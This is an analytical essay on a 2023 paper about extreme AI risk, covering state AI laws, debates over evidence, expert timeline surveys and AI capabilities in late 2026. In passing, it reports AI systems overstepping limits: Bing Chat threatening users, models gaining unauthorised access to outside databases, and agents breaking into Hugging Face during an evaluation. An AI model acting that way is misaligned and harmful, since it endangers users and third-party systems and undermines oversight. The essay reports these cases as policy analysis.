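The authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, restrict the systems' autonomy in important social roles, and halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. They were asking governments to build the capacity to halt AI development, not to halt it in 2024. Building that capacity is far less disruptive than a halt, and it makes sense even at a much lower probability that such systems will arrive soon.

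None of the three state laws creates that capacity. New York and Illinois come closest, because both require large developers to register with the state from January 2027. In Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This only slightly resembles a licence, because the statement covers only business names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

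The penalties are small for companies of this size. Operating in Illinois without the statement can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file one. A developer that fails to follow its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company that expected to make billions from a model would not hold it back to avoid these fines, so under these laws the decision to stop still rests with the developer.

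### Waiting for evidence

The main objection to these policies is that governments should not regulate harms that nobody has observed. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding AI safety bill, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand what risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Also in 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policy.

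There are good reasons for this view. A regulator who has never seen a harm may well choose the wrong remedy, and rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. Nobody can estimate how much of the harm a measure will prevent, as the inequality requires, without knowing how the harm comes about.

Casper and colleagues, who quote all these statements, reply that evidence is lacking partly because rules are lacking, which leaves companies to decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A clean safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches, which had helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

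They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more proof in order to delay regulation. This comparison is weaker because scientists had a large body of evidence about smoking by the 1960s, whereas nobody had observed a catastrophe caused by AI. The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it can't show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong.

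Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and a lack of information can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for instance by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. A lack of information is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce it. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and found in February 2025 that the United States had only one fully in place, a government AI institute. The three state laws have since added several, including incident reports and published risk assessments.

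The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. David Krueger, one of the *Science* article's 25 authors, co-wrote the reply, while Dawn Song, another of the 25, was one of the 17 researchers who had asked for a high evidentiary standard. Those 17 also favoured incident reporting and monitoring, although they did not say what regulators should do about either. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

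The disagreement is about licensing, halting and other substantive rules, and what evidence should justify them. Under a capability trigger, strict rules apply once a test shows that a model can break into computer networks. On Casado's view, regulators would also need to know how much danger the model adds to what hackers can already do. A capability trigger will sometimes impose rules on harmless systems, while requiring evidence of added danger could delay rules until after serious damage.

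There is now some evidence about hacking. Singer and colleagues report that in the year after California passed SB 53, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They think such incidents will probably become more frequent and more serious. They also expect that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research, but SB 53 has no stricter rules that would take effect at that point.

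## Reactions to the timeline, and how it has held up since 2023

### Press coverage, 2023 and 2024

Most early news stories about the paper left out its timeline premise. Mukherjee's Reuters story of 24 October, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023), opened with the request for one-third of research budgets and moved on to legal liability. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023), published the same day, covered budgets and loss of control. Neither story mentions the premise. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* also led with the budgets but quoted the premise in full.

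The premise got more attention in May 2024. The Irish Examiner's *Experts warn world leaders to 'get serious' about risks of AI* put it in the fourth paragraph, but described systems "capable of regularly outperforming humans" and left out "across many critical domains", which makes the claim sound much bigger than the paper's.

None of these four stories quotes an outside expert on whether the dates were plausible. The only opposition they mention came from businesses worried about the cost of regulation. Stuart Russell replied that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. Mukherjee quoted this line in October 2023, and the University of Oxford repeated it in its press release seven months later. People also argued about the dates, but mostly without referring to this paper.

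### Objections to short timelines

Two weeks before the paper's first version appeared, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders asked whose interests the warnings about AI served. In their essay *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security after running in the New York Times, they placed Hinton and Bengio among the "doomsayers", whose fears they said a wealthy technology elite amplifies. They contrasted this group with "reformers", who care about harms AI already causes, such as racist policing, and worried that talk of catastrophe would distract from those harms. They also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects people to see existential dangers coming in time to change course.

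The essay conflicts with the timeline premise because it treats extreme risk from AI as a far-future problem. A 45-year-old official who read the paper in 2023 would be 61 in 2039. Within about an hour, a commenter under the blog post made a similar point, writing that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years. If someone gains from a warning, that is a good reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show when the technology will arrive.

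Yann LeCun is probably the best-known critic of short timelines. He thinks that language models alone will never reason as people do, and that human-level AI is therefore a long way off. Bengio answered a similar objection in his mid-2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, without naming LeCun. He agreed that AI lacked fundamental pieces, but said companies were spending heavily to find them and might succeed within a few years. He gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, similar to the range he gave the Senate for human-level AI.

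That interval leaves at most a 5% chance that superhuman AI takes more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with Bengio's acknowledgment in the same answer that it might take "many more decades". His case for preparing doesn't depend on so much confidence, and the interval may have been only a rough hunch.

Bengio also offered a formula that shows how much the timeline matters to the overall risk:

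risk = *P*<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *P*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that someone then deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, *P*<sub>C</sub> is the probability that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *P*<sub>D</sub> is the probability that existing defences prevent a catastrophe anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that *P*<sub>B</sub> and *P*<sub>C</sub> are both 50% and *P*<sub>D</sub> is 80%. The risk is then 15% of *P*<sub>A</sub>. If *P*<sub>A</sub> is 50%, the risk is 7.5%. A sceptic who puts *P*<sub>A</sub> at 5% gets a risk of 0.75%, which is still high for a catastrophe.

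In July 2024, after numerous debates, many with LeCun, Bengio returned to the subject in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He agreed that chatbots did not reason or plan as well as people. He suggested that the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with the planning ability of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Companies began releasing reasoning models two months later, so he seems to have been right about which gap would start to close.

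This time he gave no range of years. He wrote that progress could continue at the same rate, or could stall and take decades to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task. His main argument was that laws, regulators and treaties also take years or decades to establish, so governments that wait for certainty may start too late. This is a good answer to people who want proof first, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks the chance of AGI before 2040 is negligible and therefore sees no urgency in negotiating treaties.

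The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that AI's effects will spread slowly through society even if its abilities improve quickly, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. Some readers adopted this view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor warned those readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they might have misunderstood the thesis.

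The thesis is compatible with the timeline premise, at least in the 2024 wording, which requires only that the systems exist. It does cast doubt on the "massive increase in AI deployment" that *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* predicts will follow. But some harms don't depend on wide adoption. For example, an AI system can break into a hospital's network even if the hospital doesn't use AI.

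### What experts expected

The *Science* abstract refers to rapid progress "expected by many experts". Jan Brauner, one of the article's 25 authors, had helped to run a large survey of such expectations. He was a senior author of the resulting paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared as a preprint four months before the *Science* article. The survey closed on 24 October 2023, the day the first version of the *Science* article went online. It received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, a response rate of 15%. The journal version of the survey paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, followed in October 2025.

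Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. Both groups were asked to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

| Machines outperform people at | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

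The 69-year gap is strange, because occupations consist largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain it. One possible cause is that respondents asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver.

Another change of wording made a big difference. Some people named the year by which they saw even odds that machines could do every task, and their combined forecast was 2040, 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied even odds by 2057, 34 years away. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so none of these dates is a typical respondent's answer.

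A straight line between the dates in the table gives roughly a 34% chance that AI could do every task by the end of 2039, and an 11% chance that it could do every occupation. Both are harder than the timeline premise, which requires only "many critical domains", so these researchers should have thought the premise more likely than either. In the earlier example, where the loss was a hundred times the cost of preparing, even an 11% chance would easily justify preparation. The survey therefore supports the claim that many experts thought such progress quite possible, but not that most expected it by 2039.

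The distant dates are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI even odds of being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Because researchers revised their far-future forecasts much more than their near-term ones, the distant dates seem to reflect general mood more than calculation.

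Forecasters outside the survey predicted somewhat earlier dates. According to Grace and colleagues, in 2023 the median date for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus was 2039, the last year of the period the premise covers. By 2025 the median was 2031.

Experts also disagreed about whether the date mattered. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, mostly academic AI researchers. Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% agreed that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about". But 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. The response rate was only 10%, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship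 programme, so his comparisons between professional groups are weak evidence.

Bengio knew about these disagreements. He chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that involved 30 countries and more than 70 experts. Its interim version, published just before the Seoul summit, acknowledged that experts disagreed about how capable AI already was and how its abilities might develop, the Irish Examiner reported.

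### The premise compared with AI in late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI doing what people could not. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

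The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey had expected this kind of result much later. One of their 39 tasks was to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. It was one of only six tasks that they gave less than even odds of becoming feasible within ten years, and they put its expected date after 2047. However, the task required AI to work "without more input from humans", whereas Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

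The evidence from software is more mixed. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still direct and review the work. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept AI-written changes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in its comparison, at 49.1%. Maintainers reject plenty of human work too, but this score suggests that AI code often still needs a person to correct it.

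Hacking is one of the critical domains that Bengio and colleagues named. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Few human teams could put 700 people on one target, so the attack is a good example of the advantage Bengio and colleagues saw in copying software. It is weaker evidence that any single agent was a better hacker than the best human specialists.

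The paper's other examples, social manipulation and strategic planning, are harder to judge. A computer can check a proof, and a hacking attempt either works or fails, but a strategy may take years to succeed, and luck can decide the outcome.

AI also still makes mistakes on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models probably fail less often in ordinary use. Even so, an assistant needs supervision if its answer to an easy question changes when someone rephrases it.

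Business adoption has been slow, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, citing Census Bureau figures. In McKinsey's August survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. These figures are poor evidence about how capable AI systems are, since a company may be slow to adopt a system that is better than its staff.

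Whether AI already meets the premise depends on what "many critical domains" means. If it means difficult intellectual fields in which AI can beat most professionals at well-defined problems, the best systems of late 2026 probably meet it. If it means the dangerous abilities the paper lists, AI is clearly strong at hacking, but its superiority in manipulation and strategy is unproven. If a system has to do most economically important work reliably without supervision, the premise has not yet come true.

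### Current forecasts and the record of past ones

LeCun has not changed his mind. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that he told Axios in May that AI was "still not very good at reasoning" and that human-level AI was not coming any time soon. He added that company heads have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. LeCun has an interest too, since he founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to pursue an alternative to language models. His forecast is also compatible with the premise, which requires less than human-level AI and has thirteen years left.

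Other forecasters now expect far more capable AI than the premise requires, and much sooner. The AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Later that month, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" by the same date, according to the news site Digg.

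The recent record gives some reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was also too cautious, expecting AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, when it had already reached 94% by September.

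Forecasters had done better in 2025. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a hacking test, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI called the forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, fairly close, but later raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, well above the median forecast of 60%. None of these forecasts was too high, and Todd's results suggest that the underestimates grew in 2026, which supports the authors' 2023 warning about surprises.

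Todd found that when company leaders predicted something would happen within six months, it tended to take six to 18 months, so their forecasts were too short by a factor of up to three. If the AI Futures Project's forecast were too short by a factor of three, the date at which it gives AI roughly even odds of beating top experts at virtually all tasks would move from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2030. For that date to fall after 2039, the forecast would have to be too short by a factor of about 11.
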